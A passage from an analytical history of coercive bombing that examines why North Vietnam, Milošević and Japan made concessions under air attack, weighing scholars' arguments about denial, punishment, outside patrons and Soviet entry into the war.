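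In early October Hanoi offered a draft agreement, and on 23 October Nixon stopped bombing the northern part of the country. Then South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, rejected the draft. Washington asked for changes, Hanoi reopened points of its own, and the talks broke down in December. Nixon responded with Linebacker II, which lasted from 18 to 29 December, with a pause on Christmas Day. B-52 heavy bombers flew 729 sorties, mainly against railways, airfields and storage sites around Hanoi and Haiphong, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Linebacker II* (2012). North Vietnamese missiles brought down 15 of the bombers. The raids killed 1,318 people in Hanoi and 305 in Haiphong, according to Weapons and Warfare.

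| | Rolling Thunder | Linebacker I | Linebacker II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | March 1965 – October 1968 | May – October 1972 | 18–29 December 1972 |
| Bombs on the North | About 600,000 tons | About 155,000 tons (from April) | About 20,000 tons |
| Main targets | Roads, railways, bridges; later oil, power and factories | Railways, bridges, oil and power, with ports mined | Railways, airfields, storage and power near Hanoi and Haiphong |
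| Main limits | Gradual approval of targets; zones around Hanoi, Haiphong and the Chinese border | Few after the first weeks | Bombers had to avoid housing and prison camps |
| US aircraft lost | More than 900 | About 100 | 26 |
| Civilian deaths | Up to about 52,000 | No reliable count | About 1,600 |
| Demand | Stop supporting the war in the South | Accept a ceasefire and return prisoners | Resume talks and sign |
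| Result | Talks, but more support for the war | Draft agreement | Agreement close to the October draft |

### Why Hanoi signed

Pape and Clodfelter both argue that bombing worked better in 1972 because North Vietnam had become more vulnerable to it. Guerrillas who fought one day a month could wait for supplies, but an army with tanks needed fuel and ammunition every day. Clodfelter quotes Robert Thompson, a British counterinsurgency expert, who said that nobody can refuel tanks from "water bottles carried on bicycles". In Pape's terms this was denial, because bombing lowered p(B), the North's chance of winning the war soon. Bombing could not do this while the North relied on guerrillas.

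Haun and Jackson, in *Breaker of Armies*, agree with Pape and Clodfelter that air power mattered, but argue that air attacks on North Vietnamese troops at the front and just behind it did far more than the Linebacker campaigns to stop the invasion and bring about an agreement. The dates support them on the invasion. North Vietnam had stockpiled supplies before it attacked, and its last major assaults on the towns of An Loc and Kontum failed in May, before the mines and the bombing of railways could have caused serious shortages in the South. The shortages may have mattered more by September, when South Vietnamese troops retook the city of Quang Tri. If Haun and Jackson are right, the case still supports Pape's general argument for denial, but it is much weaker evidence that bombing a country's ports, railways and power stations works.

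Many American air commanders concluded more simply that Linebacker II had finally used enough force and that similar raids in 1965 would have won the war. The tonnage gives this view limited support. Linebacker I dropped about 60 percent more bombs a month than Rolling Thunder had, and Linebacker II dropped about 20,000 tons in 11 days of bombing. In 1965, however, the North had no large invasion force to supply, and the Viet Cong would still have needed few supplies after a few days of heavy raids.

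The agreement signed on 27 January 1973 differed only slightly from the October terms, which suggests that the December bombing did not force Hanoi to submit. The changes included firmer wording about the border zone between North and South and a vaguer role for a council that was to organise elections. John Negroponte, an aide to Nixon's negotiator Henry Kissinger, reportedly joked that the United States had bombed North Vietnam into accepting American concessions. The raids probably got Hanoi to return to the table and stop arguing over details. They also helped Nixon show Thieu that he might bomb again if the North broke the agreement.

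Nixon also faced a deadline. *Patterns and Predictability*, a study of the December raids, explains that Congress was likely to cut off money for the war when it returned in January, so Hanoi's negotiators expected American politics to force a withdrawal without any concessions from them.

Both sides had made large concessions before December. Hanoi had dropped its demand that Thieu resign before any ceasefire. Washington had agreed to withdraw all its forces while about 150,000 North Vietnamese troops stayed in the South. According to Clodfelter, Hanoi's first aim in the autumn talks was to get American aircraft and ships out of the war, and the agreement achieved this.

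A simple calculation shows how much the change in American demands could matter. Suppose Hanoi valued uniting Vietnam at 100, gave itself an even chance of doing so by fighting on, and expected to suffer 20 in further losses. Fighting on would then be worth 30. Hanoi would refuse Johnson's demand that it stop supporting the war, because he offered almost nothing in return. If the 1973 terms left Hanoi a 40 percent chance of taking the South later, signing would be worth 40, and it would accept. Bombing could make Hanoi more willing to sign by raising its expected losses or lowering its chance of an early victory, but the easier terms also made a great difference.

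People in Vietnam remember the December raids as a victory, "Dien Bien Phu in the Air", according to *Operation „Linebacker II“*. The name refers to the 1954 battle in which Vietnamese forces defeated France. North Vietnam conquered the South in April 1975, so the 1973 agreement only delayed what the bombing was meant to prevent.

### Factories the bombers could not reach

North Vietnam had two powerful patrons, the Soviet Union and China, which supplied it while it was under attack. By January 1969 the bombing had cost it an estimated $770 million in lost property and production, while its allies had sent about $3 billion in economic and military aid. The comparison is crude, because no amount of aid could compensate people for dead relatives. But it shows why destroying the North's factories did so little to weaken its army, which depended on factories in the Soviet Union and China.

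The Soviet Union and China, which supplied North Vietnam, were a sanctuary, meaning territory that the attacker will not or cannot strike. Bombing a Soviet arms factory could have started a nuclear war. American pilots could attack Soviet weapons only after the weapons had reached North Vietnam and the North Vietnamese had begun to disperse them. Because North Vietnam bordered China, a naval blockade could not cut off all its supplies. Even in 1972, with the ports closed, some supplies came in by road, and fuel arrived through a pipeline from China.

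China also sent people. Pentagon analysts estimated in 1968 that 40,000 Chinese were maintaining North Vietnam's roads and railways. Chinese accounts published later give a peak of about 170,000 troops in 1967, including anti-aircraft gunners as well as engineers and railway workers. They freed North Vietnamese soldiers to go south and made an American invasion of the North more dangerous, because American forces would have had to fight Chinese troops from the start.

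Bombing could increase the aid a country received from its allies. The first Jason study, in 1966, found that the attacks had encouraged the Soviet Union to give North Vietnam more material and political support than it might otherwise have given. The Soviet Union and China were rivals by then, and neither wanted to look less loyal to a communist ally under attack. Between 1965 and 1967, North Vietnam received $490 million in economic aid above its earlier average. That was slightly more than the $458 million that Pentagon analysts thought it had lost in production and destroyed property over the same period.

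By 1972, however, both the Soviet Union and China wanted better relations with the United States. The Soviet Union went ahead with its summit two weeks after the United States mined Haiphong. Walt Rostow, Johnson's former national security adviser, told Clodfelter that China stopped sending goods to North Vietnam for three weeks and blocked Soviet shipments across its territory for three months. If Rostow was right, a political decision in Beijing, rather than American bombing, caused some of the fall in imports that summer.

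### American supplies to Britain

Britain also depended on factories its attacker could not reach. In May 1940, as France was collapsing, the British chiefs of staff considered whether Britain could fight on alone. They assumed full economic and financial support from the United States and doubted that Britain had any chance of success without it. Germany had no bomber that could reach American factories and return. Hitler also restrained his submarines from attacking American ships for most of 1941, because he did not yet want war with the United States.

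At first Britain had to pay for American aircraft, machine tools, steel and fuel, and by December 1940 Churchill was warning President Roosevelt that it would soon run out of dollars. The Lend-Lease Act, which Roosevelt signed on 11 March 1941, let Britain receive American goods without paying cash. The United States supplied roughly a tenth of the British Empire's munitions in 1941, although Britain had ordered and paid for most of them before the act.

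The first Lend-Lease food reached Britain at the end of May 1941, after the Blitz had ended, so it can't explain why Londoners endured the bombing. Earlier American purchases helped keep the air force and factories supplied, and Canada and the rest of the empire contributed a great deal. The promise of American help affected Churchill's government sooner, because it gave ministers a reason to think that holding out could eventually lead to victory. In Pape's rule, that promise raised p(B) long before most of the goods arrived.

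Britain's supply line was much more exposed than North Vietnam's. Its supplies had to cross the Atlantic, and German submarines, aircraft and surface ships sank more than 500,000 tons of Allied and neutral shipping in each of March, April and May 1941. A patron's factories can be safe from attack and still be of little use if the attacker can stop the deliveries.

### Iraq without a patron

A society can endure without a patron's help, as Iraq did after 1990. When Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Soviet Union, its main arms supplier, stopped deliveries and voted for the United Nations sanctions. No other power replaced it. Iraqi engineers repaired the power grid largely with spare parts and equipment from damaged stations, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

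Despite its isolation, Iraq earned money for its security forces by smuggling oil through Turkey and Syria and trading with Jordan. But smugglers and neighbours who wanted cheap oil did not replace the tanks and aircraft Iraq had lost, and nobody promised to defend it. The government relied instead on its loyal troops and its control of food rations.

Iraq's army did much worse than its government. The coalition's ground attack drove it out of Kuwait in 100 hours, and by 2003 it was weaker still. Hitler likewise refused to surrender in 1945, although he had no patron and his army was running out of fuel. A government can therefore keep refusing demands without outside help, at least until an invading army arrives. A patron matters more for its ability to keep fighting effectively.

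### What a patron can and cannot provide

A patron can replace lost goods faster than a poor country could make them, as the Soviet Union did with North Vietnam's trucks and missiles. It can also speed up repairs. China sent railway engineers to North Vietnam, and European countries have sent transformers to Ukraine. A patron can also give a government hope of winning, or at least of outlasting its attacker, which may matter more than any shipment when ministers are deciding whether to surrender.

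A patron can supply air defences, but it can't protect most people from the bombs. North Vietnamese civilians spent years in shelters and lost their homes, and imported wheat did not fully replace the consumer goods they used to have. A patron also can't easily supply a government that its own soldiers will fight for. South Vietnam's patron, the United States, was the richest country in the world and had given it one of the largest air forces. After 1973 Congress cut military aid to about a third of its earlier level, which left the army short of fuel and ammunition. But much of that army collapsed in March and April 1975 after Thieu ordered a badly planned retreat, and the North captured large amounts of American equipment.

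A patron also has its own interests and may threaten to withhold supplies to make its client give in. Thieu objected to the January 1973 agreement because it left North Vietnamese troops in his country. Nixon warned him that the United States would sign without him if necessary and that he would then lose American aid. Thieu accepted the agreement a few days later. He gave up more that January under pressure from his ally than Hanoi did after the December bombing. Truman had used the same kind of pressure on the French in the Aosta Valley, and Russia's withdrawal of support may have had a similar effect on Serbia in 1999.

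## Why Milošević gave way over Bosnia and Kosovo

NATO bombed Serb forces in Bosnia in 1995 and Serbia itself in 1999. After each campaign Slobodan Milošević, who dominated Serbian politics throughout the 1990s, accepted a settlement for the Serb side. Supporters of air power cite these campaigns more often than any others. In 1995, after three years of failed diplomacy, NATO bombed for about two weeks, and the warring parties agreed on peace within three months. In 1999 NATO did not invade and lost no airmen in combat, yet Serbia gave up control of Kosovo while its army there was largely intact.

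That result persuaded the military historian John Keegan, who had not wanted to believe it, that air power had won a war (quoted in Byman and Waxman 2000, *Kosovo and the Great Air Power Debate*). Lambeth (2010), an analyst at the research institute RAND, counts both the Bosnia and Kosovo campaigns among the wars in which air power prevailed.

### Deliberate Force and the armies on the ground

When Bosnia left Yugoslavia in 1992, Bosnian Serb forces seized about 70 percent of it with Serbia's help and besieged the capital, Sarajevo. In July 1995 they captured Srebrenica, a town under United Nations protection, and killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. On 28 August a mortar bomb killed 37 people in a Sarajevo market. Owen's *The Balkans Air Campaign Study* calls this attack the trigger for NATO's campaign, Operation Deliberate Force, which began two days later.

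NATO demanded that the Bosnian Serbs stop attacking Sarajevo and the other protected towns, pull their heavy weapons back from the city, and let people and supplies in. Its aircraft flew about 3,500 sorties and dropped just over 1,000 bombs, about 70 percent of them guided. They hit air defences, ammunition depots, communications and bridges. NATO paused the bombing in early September to let the Bosnian Serbs comply, and resumed it when they did not move the weapons. On 14 September the Bosnian Serb leaders agreed to withdraw them, and NATO stopped bombing. The bombing was the main reason they made this limited concession.

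The bombing deserves less credit for the peace settlement, because the Bosnian Serbs were also losing the ground war. In early August the Croatian army had retaken the Krajina, a Serb-held region of Croatia, in four days. At least 150,000 Serbs fled, and Milošević did not send his army to help. In September Croatian and Bosnian government troops advanced through western Bosnia. By the ceasefire in October, the Bosnian Serbs held only about half of Bosnia.

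Milošević also wanted relief from the United Nations sanctions that had crippled Serbia's economy since 1992. A year before Deliberate Force, he was already pressing the Bosnian Serbs to settle. In August 1994 he closed the border to most trade with them after they rejected a peace plan that offered them 49 percent of Bosnia.

The Bosnian Serb leaders authorised Milošević to negotiate for them on 29 August 1995, the day before the bombing began. They may have expected NATO to retaliate for the market attack, but the air campaign itself can't explain that decision. On 8 September, while NATO was bombing, the negotiators agreed that Bosnia would remain one state and that the Serbs would run 49 percent of it, the share Milošević had supported in 1994.

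The final agreement, reached at Dayton, Ohio, on 21 November, kept to that figure. It required the Bosnian Serbs to give up little land beyond what they had already lost, although Milošević also surrendered the Serb-held suburbs of Sarajevo. The United Nations suspended its sanctions on Serbia the next day.

The air strikes probably helped the ground offensives, because the Bosnian Serbs had too few men for their long front and relied on roads and telephones to move them where they were most needed. The case is good evidence for denial by aircraft and armies together, but it provides little evidence of what aircraft could have achieved alone.

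### Seventy-eight days over Serbia

Kosovo was a province of Serbia with a large Albanian majority. Many Serbs saw it as the birthplace of their culture, and Milošević had risen to power by promising to keep it under Serb control. By 1998 his forces were fighting the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), guerrillas who wanted independence. In early 1999, at Rambouillet in France, Western governments proposed self-government for Kosovo under the protection of a NATO-led force.

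Brookings' *Winning Ugly* (2016) notes that NATO wanted only autonomy for Kosovo and even offered to disarm the KLA. Most observers thought a long bombing campaign unlikely because it seemed out of proportion to these aims. Milošević refused the terms, and NATO began bombing on 24 March. Many allied leaders expected him to give in within days. President Clinton said at the start that he did not intend to send troops to fight.

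Serb forces responded by driving Albanians from their homes. According to The Strategy Bridge's *A Tantalizing Success*, about 950,000 people fled Kosovo and almost 600,000 more had to move within it, together some 90 percent of the population. Half of the expulsions happened in the first two weeks, and the bombing did nothing to stop them. Hosmer's *The Conflict Over Kosovo* (2001), a RAND study for the US Air Force, argues that Milošević expected the refugee crisis to make the bombing look counterproductive. Instead, it made NATO governments more determined.

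At first, Serbs rallied to Milošević. As many as 100,000 people gathered for daily concerts in Belgrade, many wearing paper targets to mock the bombers. By the third week of May, the audience had shrunk to a few dozen. The city had air-raid warnings on all but three nights of the war, and the alerts averaged almost ten hours a day.

General Michael Short, who ran the air war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he would have "turned the lights out" in Belgrade on the first night. NATO governments approved such targets only gradually. On 2 May aircraft dropped conductive filaments on Serbia's electrical equipment, causing widespread but temporary blackouts. On 22 May they began using laser-guided bombs to do lasting damage. Those attacks reportedly cut off about 70 percent of Serbia's power, and many towns also lost running water.

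By early June NATO had hit about 50 bridges, nine major power facilities, 14 industrial sites and both the country's oil refineries. NATO aimed most of its weapons at the armed forces, so these and similar targets made up less than 15 percent of the nearly 10,000 points it hit. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths in the whole campaign.

On 2 June Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari and Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin brought NATO's final terms to Belgrade. Milošević accepted them the next day, and NATO suspended the bombing on 10 June, once his forces had begun to leave Kosovo.

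### Rambouillet and the June terms

In *The War for Kosovo*, Posen treats Milošević's decisions to fight and to settle as strategic. If Milošević was fighting for better terms, he partly succeeded.

| | Rambouillet | June 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Serb forces | Most leave over 6 to 12 months; about 2,600 border guards, police and customs officers stay | All leave within 11 days; a few hundred may return later |
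| Foreign troops | NATO-led force in Kosovo | Force under a UN mandate, but with NATO in command |
| NATO's access | All of Yugoslavia (by then only Serbia and Montenegro) | Kosovo only |
| Kosovo's future | Later settlement based partly on "the will of the people" | Self-government, with no mention of a vote |
| Civil administration | A European security organisation, the OSCE, oversees it | The United Nations oversees it |

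Milošević gained most from the change to Kosovo's future, because its Albanian majority would certainly have voted for independence. NATO also made what looks like a large concession by giving up access to the rest of Yugoslavia, though Hosmer notes that Serb leaders did not cite that access at the time as a reason for refusing to sign. In return, Milošević had to withdraw his forces faster and more completely, and most Kosovo Serbs soon began to flee. Kosovo still declared independence in 2008.

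Milošević presented the June terms as a success on television. The improvements help explain how he could sign in June after refusing in March, but not why he signed when he did. On 6 May, the leading industrial countries and Russia had already proposed a UN role and respect for Yugoslavia's borders. Milošević also said later that the final offer was "far more unfavorable" than the one he had discussed with Chernomyrdin a few days earlier.

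### Fear of worse bombing and unrest

Hosmer concludes that Milošević gave in mainly because he feared the bombing that would follow a refusal. When he heard the terms on 2 June, he reportedly asked each envoy whether accepting them would stop the bombing. That night he told party leaders that rejecting the document would mean "the destruction of our state and nation". In a December 2000 interview, he again said that refusing would have brought even heavier bombing.

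He had reason to believe this. NATO had increased its strike aircraft from 214 to 535 and was flying more than 300 strike sorties a day, about twice as many as at the start of May. Three-quarters of Yugoslav homes depended on electricity for heating, either directly or to pump hot water, so a blackout that lasted into winter would have been far worse than one in June.

The Serbs also overestimated what NATO was willing to do. NATO's commanders thought political limits on targets were holding them back, but many Serbs believed accidental hits on civilians were deliberate. After American bombs struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May, one resident concluded that the United States had done it to show its power. These mistakes made NATO's threat more convincing than its actual plans would have.

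Hosmer suggests that the heavy opening attack Short wanted might have left Serb leaders with too little to lose, which fits Schelling's advice to hold destruction in reserve. Such an attack might also have shortened the war, and the record can't settle the question.

The testimony is open to doubt, however, because officials who had just given up Kosovo had good reason to exaggerate how bad the alternative was. General Nebojša Pavković, who commanded the army there, told angry reservists that NATO would have razed every city in Serbia. Hosmer acknowledges such exaggeration but still thinks the leaders expected much worse bombing, which is believable because NATO's attacks were growing.

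Other writers put more weight on politics inside Serbia. Lake (2009), in *The Limits of Coercive Airpower*, argues that Milošević could reject NATO's terms until discontent among his own supporters made his position untenable. In mid-May, families in Kruševac, a town that had long voted for his party, demanded that soldiers be brought back from Kosovo. More than 500 reservists reportedly deserted and went home. Some of his associates owned factories that NATO was bombing, and by June they were pressing him to settle.

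Hosmer accepts much of this evidence but concludes that war-weariness mainly made it safe for Milošević to concede, since a public that would have punished him for surrendering in March was relieved when he did so in June. Lake argues instead that discontent made it dangerous for him to hold out. Both may have happened, but the police contained all the protests, and none came close to the uprising Douhet had predicted.

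Crane (2001) agrees in *Sky High* that NATO succeeded by destroying civilian infrastructure, not by hitting tanks or paralysing Serbia's armed forces. This makes Kosovo one of the better cases for coercion by punishing civilians. The army's losses were small, and Serb officials did not mention them as a major reason for giving in.

### The KLA and the threat of invasion

The KLA probably mattered least. It claimed about 24,000 fighters, but by mid-May only 3,000 to 5,000 remained inside Kosovo. In late May it attacked across the Albanian border with heavy NATO bombing in support, but advanced only a few miles in two weeks. The attack came at the right time to have influenced Milošević, but it did too little to threaten his hold on the province.

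The threat of invasion is harder to dismiss. On 18 May Clinton said he was not ruling out any option, and NATO soon decided to enlarge its planned peacekeeping force to as many as 50,000 troops. But NATO commanders thought they would need 150,000 to 175,000 troops to drive Serb forces out of Kosovo, and assembling them would take two to three months. General Mike Jackson, who led the NATO troops in Macedonia, later said his troops were not at all ready to fight their way in.

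Hosmer therefore thinks Milošević worried less about invasion than about bombing. He notes that neither Milošević nor officials who knew his thinking gave the threat of invasion as a reason for the decision. However, one senior Yugoslav official told American auditors that it was a primary factor. The others' silence is weak evidence, because men like Pavković, who insisted that his army would have won a ground war, were unlikely to admit fearing one.

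### Russia and the last week

Milošević had counted on Russia to restrain NATO. President Boris Yeltsin condemned the bombing, but he needed Western loans and did not want a war. By late May his officials believed that NATO was preparing to invade. Strobe Talbott, the American negotiator, had deliberately told them that an invasion remained an option. A former Russian diplomat, Oleg Levitin, wrote that only this belief persuaded Moscow to help negotiate a NATO-led force. The threat of invasion may therefore have influenced Milošević mainly by changing Russia's policy.

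On 27 May Milošević was still asking to keep 15,000 troops and 10,000 police in Kosovo, and wanted no peacekeepers from the countries bombing him. A week later he dropped both demands. NATO had been doing lasting damage to the power grid since 22 May, and its attacks grew steadily in that last week, but Russia's position changed suddenly. On the morning of 2 June Russia agreed that all Serb forces must leave Kosovo, and hours later Chernomyrdin sat beside Ahtisaari as he presented the terms.

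Russia's change of position thus best explains why Milošević gave way when he did, but its effect can't be separated from fear of bombing. He said that if he had refused an offer Russia supported, NATO would have felt free to bomb much harder. Suppose he valued control of Kosovo at 100, saw a 40 percent chance of keeping it with Russia's support, and expected 30 in further damage. By Pape's rule, R is 10 and he holds out. If losing Russia's support cuts his chance to 10 percent, R falls to −20. If it instead doubles the expected damage, R also falls to −20. Russia's decision probably did some of both, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

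Prospect's *Why Milosevic cracked* offers another explanation, that Milošević expected Russian troops to secure northeastern Kosovo for Serbia. Russian soldiers did rush to the airport at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, before NATO arrived. But Hungary, Bulgaria and Romania refused to let reinforcements fly over their territory, and on 18 June Russia gave up its claim to a separate sector. The dates are as consistent with a Russian attempt to save face as with a secret plan.

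Byman and Waxman think three factors probably influenced Milošević most: concern about unrest, the prospect of invasion, and his failure to win Russian support or hurt NATO. They warn that evidence about his thinking was thin, but their explanation is plausible, and bombing contributed to all three factors. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, told Congress that a successful air campaign was the one indispensable condition for victory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nine Myths About Kosovo*. The evidence supports Clark's claim much better than Keegan's.

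### A province and not the regime

Kosovo mattered greatly to Serbs, but NATO did not ask for Serbia itself or for Milošević's resignation. On 27 May a UN war crimes tribunal announced charges against him, but the June terms did not require him to stand trial. The Belgrade news agency BETA suggested that the charges gave him another reason to settle, because he could best avoid arrest by staying in power in a country that still functioned. If NATO had demanded that he surrender to the court, complying would have endangered him at least as much as more bombing.

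Milošević stayed in office for 16 months after the bombing stopped. In September 2000 he lost an election and tried to deny the result, and huge protests forced him out in early October. War damage had worsened the economic hardship that turned voters against him. During the bombing, the opposition politician Zoran Djindjić had called his own party the war's biggest loser, because Serbs associated it with the West. Djindjić became prime minister in January 2001, and that June his government sent Milošević to the tribunal.

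## Why Japan surrendered in 1945

In August 1945 Japan's leaders accepted foreign occupation of their whole country. They still had 2.5 million combat-equipped troops and 9,000 kamikaze aircraft at home, according to the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *Japan's Struggle to End the War* (1946). The surrender was probably the largest concession any government has made under bombing while it could still fight. Milošević, by comparison, gave up one province and stayed in office. Historians have attributed Japan's surrender to the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack on Japanese-held Manchuria, the army's poor prospects against an invasion, and months of conventional bombing and blockade.

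### The burned cities and Japan's two plans

On the night of 9–10 March 1945, American bombers burned nearly 16 square miles of Tokyo and killed about 90,000 people, according to Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*. They later burned more than sixty other cities, some with only about 30,000 inhabitants. According to Wilson's *The Winning Weapon?* (2007), they attacked a city every other day on average that summer, and the raids left more than 8 million people homeless. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946) estimated that nine months of air attack, including the atomic bombs, killed about 330,000 people.

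Eight men decided whether Japan would fight on. They were Emperor Hirohito, his chief adviser Koichi Kido, and the six members of the Supreme War Council: Prime Minister Suzuki, Foreign Minister Togo, Navy Minister Yonai, Army Minister Anami, and the army and navy chiefs of staff, Umezu and Toyoda. The council and the cabinet acted only when everyone agreed, so the army could block a surrender. The historian Richard Frank points out in *Ending the Pacific War* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2009) that there is no record of any of the eight proposing terms for surrender before Hiroshima.

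Japan's leaders knew that they were losing, but they had two plans for getting better terms. The army's plan, Ketsu-Go, was to inflict such heavy losses on the first American landing that Washington would negotiate. The army correctly expected that landing to be in southern Kyushu. Until at least May, Hirohito also hoped for a major victory before any peace talks, according to the National WWII Museum's *To Bear the Unbearable*. The other plan was to have the Soviet Union, still neutral towards Japan, mediate a settlement. The council never agreed on what to offer Moscow and did not know that Stalin had already promised to join the war against Japan.

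On 26 July the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces. Stalin had not signed it, so Japan's leaders put off a decision and waited for Moscow's reply.

### From Hiroshima to the emperor's broadcast

The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August killed at least 70,000 people immediately. When the cabinet met the next day, the army questioned whether the bomb was atomic and insisted on sending investigators. On 8 August the emperor told Togo that the war should end as soon as possible. But that evening in Moscow, the Soviet foreign minister gave Japan's ambassador a declaration of war instead of an answer about mediation. Within an hour Soviet tanks were crossing into Manchuria.

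The news reached Tokyo at about four in the morning on 9 August, and the council met at about ten. During the meeting, members learned that a second atomic bomb had hit Nagasaki, where at least 39,000 people died at once. Suzuki, Togo and Yonai wanted to accept the Potsdam terms if the emperor kept his position. Anami, Umezu and Toyoda added three conditions: there would be no occupation, Japan would disarm its own forces, and Japan would try its own war criminals. The cabinet could not agree either, so Suzuki asked the emperor to decide. At about three in the morning on 10 August, in the palace bomb shelter, Hirohito sided with Togo.

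Washington's answer, the Byrnes Note, divided the Japanese government again. On 14 August Hirohito intervened a second time and told his ministers to accept it. That night army officers tried to seize the palace and find the recording he had made for broadcast, but the coup failed. The public heard the recording on 15 August, and Anami killed himself the same day. On 17 August Hirohito issued a separate imperial proclamation telling the armed forces to stop fighting.

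### The atomic bombs

Frank and the historian Sadao Asada both argue that the atomic bombs did most to bring about the decision to surrender. Asada stresses that the bomb was a greater shock than the Soviet attack on Manchuria, because it struck Japan itself and came as a surprise, while the army had long thought a Soviet attack possible.

Suzuki told American interrogators in December 1945 that the council had not believed bombing alone could defeat Japan, so it had expected the United States to invade. After the bomb, it concluded that the Americans no longer needed to land. Ketsu-Go depended on defeating an invasion, so if Suzuki was right, the bomb lowered Japan's chance of success, p(B) in Pape's rule, as well as threatening civilians.

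Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, replies that the government's policy did not change after Hiroshima. On 7 August, right after the cabinet meeting, Togo cabled the embassy in Moscow, telling it to get a Soviet answer immediately. The army still expected an invasion. Toyoda later said he had doubted that the Americans could drop such bombs often. Anami told colleagues that the Americans might have more than 100 of the bombs and might hit Tokyo next, but he still wanted to fight on.

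Frank argues that the Nagasaki bombing undermined the claim that the Americans had few bombs. But the news did not change any council member's position, and according to Japan's official military history, there is no record that anyone treated the bombing's effect as serious.

Wilson goes further and doubts that the leaders saw Hiroshima as very different from earlier raids. A raid by 500 bombers could drop 4 to 5 kilotons of bombs, while the atomic bomb's yield was 16 kilotons. Of the 25 cities attacked in the three weeks before Hiroshima, eight suffered greater damage than Hiroshima, though none had as many casualties. This helps explain why leaders who had accepted the loss of so many cities did not surrender at once. But it understates what was new about the bomb, because a single aircraft could now destroy a city and future attacks might do much more harm than Japan had already suffered.

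### Soviet entry into the war

Wilson's main argument is that Japan could still seek Soviet mediation or fight a decisive battle after Hiroshima, but could do neither after the Soviet attack. The Soviet Union could not mediate a war it had joined, and Japan could not fight a decisive battle against two invaders. Japan had moved its best units south to meet the Americans, leaving two divisions and a brigade to defend the northern island of Hokkaido.

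Hasegawa puts more weight on politics. Soviet entry ended the only peace effort the government was making. It also made a quick surrender to the United States look like the best way to save the throne, because Soviet occupiers might abolish it. On 13 August Suzuki reportedly warned that if Japan delayed, the Soviet Union would take Hokkaido as well as Manchuria and Korea. That report comes from a popular Japanese history that doesn't cite its sources, though it would be excellent evidence if confirmed.

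Asada's claim that the army expected a Soviet attack is only partly right. In July the general staff judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack that year. When one colonel predicted an attack as early as 10 August, another told him he was exaggerating the danger. The deputy chief of staff, Torashiro Kawabe, wrote in his diary on 9 August, "The Soviets have finally risen!", and admitted he had been wrong. On 7 August he had written more calmly that reports from Hiroshima had seriously disturbed him.

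But leaders who were shocked were not necessarily ready to surrender. Kawabe responded to the Soviet attack by proposing martial law and a military dictatorship so that Japan could keep fighting. Umezu told the emperor that the attack was unfavourable but did not invalidate Ketsu-Go. When an interrogator asked Kawabe in 1949 whether the bomb or the Soviet attack had been more decisive, he said he could not give a definite answer. Toyoda thought the Soviet attack had done more to hasten the surrender.

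The council would probably have met on 9 August even without the Soviet attack. Wilson notes that it met about six hours after the Soviet news but had not met in the three days after Hiroshima. But it took a day for Tokyo to learn what had happened at Hiroshima, and on the evening of 8 August, before anyone in Tokyo knew of the Soviet attack, Suzuki had already ordered a council meeting for the next day. The council could not meet earlier because some military leaders had other commitments. Hasegawa reasonably argues that this shows how little urgency they felt.

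### What the emperor said

Both sides also cite Hirohito's words. His broadcast of 15 August mentioned a "new and most cruel bomb" but not the Soviet Union. His rescript of 17 August gave Soviet entry as a reason to stop fighting and did not mention the bomb.

Frank attributes the difference between the rescripts to their audiences. Overseas commanders faced a direct threat from the Soviet army, but not from atomic bombs, which they did not understand. This is convincing, but the same reasoning weakens the broadcast as evidence that the bomb led to the surrender, because it addressed people who had spent months under air attack. Each rescript gave the reason most likely to persuade its audience. A cabinet statement on 15 August gave both reasons, as did a radio address by Suzuki.

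The records of the private meetings are not much more help. Frank says that on 10 August Hirohito cited the destructiveness of atomic and conventional air attacks, and Japan's poor preparations against invasion, but not the Soviet Union. Hasegawa traces the reference to atomic bombs to one journal, by Anami's brother-in-law, who was not in the room. None of the participants recalled Hirohito mentioning the bombs. The cabinet secretary, Hisatsune Sakomizu, who was present, gave American investigators a paraphrase in which Hirohito spoke of conditions abroad and at home and complained that the armed forces had fallen far short of their plans, but mentioned neither the bomb nor the Soviets. On 14 August Hirohito cited the Soviet entry into the war and the enemy's "scientific power".

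Later testimony is no more reliable, because Japan's leaders had reasons to credit the bomb. Kido said it let military men blame science for their defeat rather than their own errors, and Sakomizu called it "a clever pretext". Hasegawa reasonably defends the officers who instead stressed Soviet entry, since their American interrogators would probably have preferred to hear that the bomb had won the war.

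### The prospect of invasion

Pape argues that Japan surrendered mainly because its leaders recognised that they could not hold the home islands. The blockade had deprived the army of fuel and equipment, and the loss of Okinawa had given the Americans a base for invasion. The Soviet attack then showed how badly Japanese troops might perform. Pape thinks Japan would have surrendered at about the same time even if the United States had not bombed its cities or used the atomic bomb.

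Hirohito's complaint about the armed forces fits this explanation well. So does Kawabe's diary, which records that the two chiefs of staff could only tell the emperor that defeat was not certain. Kawabe admitted that he would have had to say the same.

However, Ketsu-Go could succeed even if Japan lost the battle, as long as the invaders suffered more casualties than the United States would accept. American commanders increasingly feared that they would. Intercepted messages showed so many Japanese troops gathering on Kyushu that the invaders might have no advantage in numbers. Admiral Nimitz, the senior naval officer in the Pacific, had withdrawn his support for the landing. Pape's explanation therefore fits the emperor, who had lost faith in his generals, better than it fits Anami and Umezu. The army's weakness had also developed over many months, so it can't explain why Japan surrendered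 in the second week of August unless the Soviet attack or the bombs suddenly made it harder to ignore.

### The Survey's claim about bombing and blockade

The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that air supremacy over Japan was the major factor in the timing of the surrender. It added that Japan would "certainly" have surrendered before 31 December 1945, and probably before 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry into the war or a planned invasion. Critics of the atomic bombings relied on this statement for decades.

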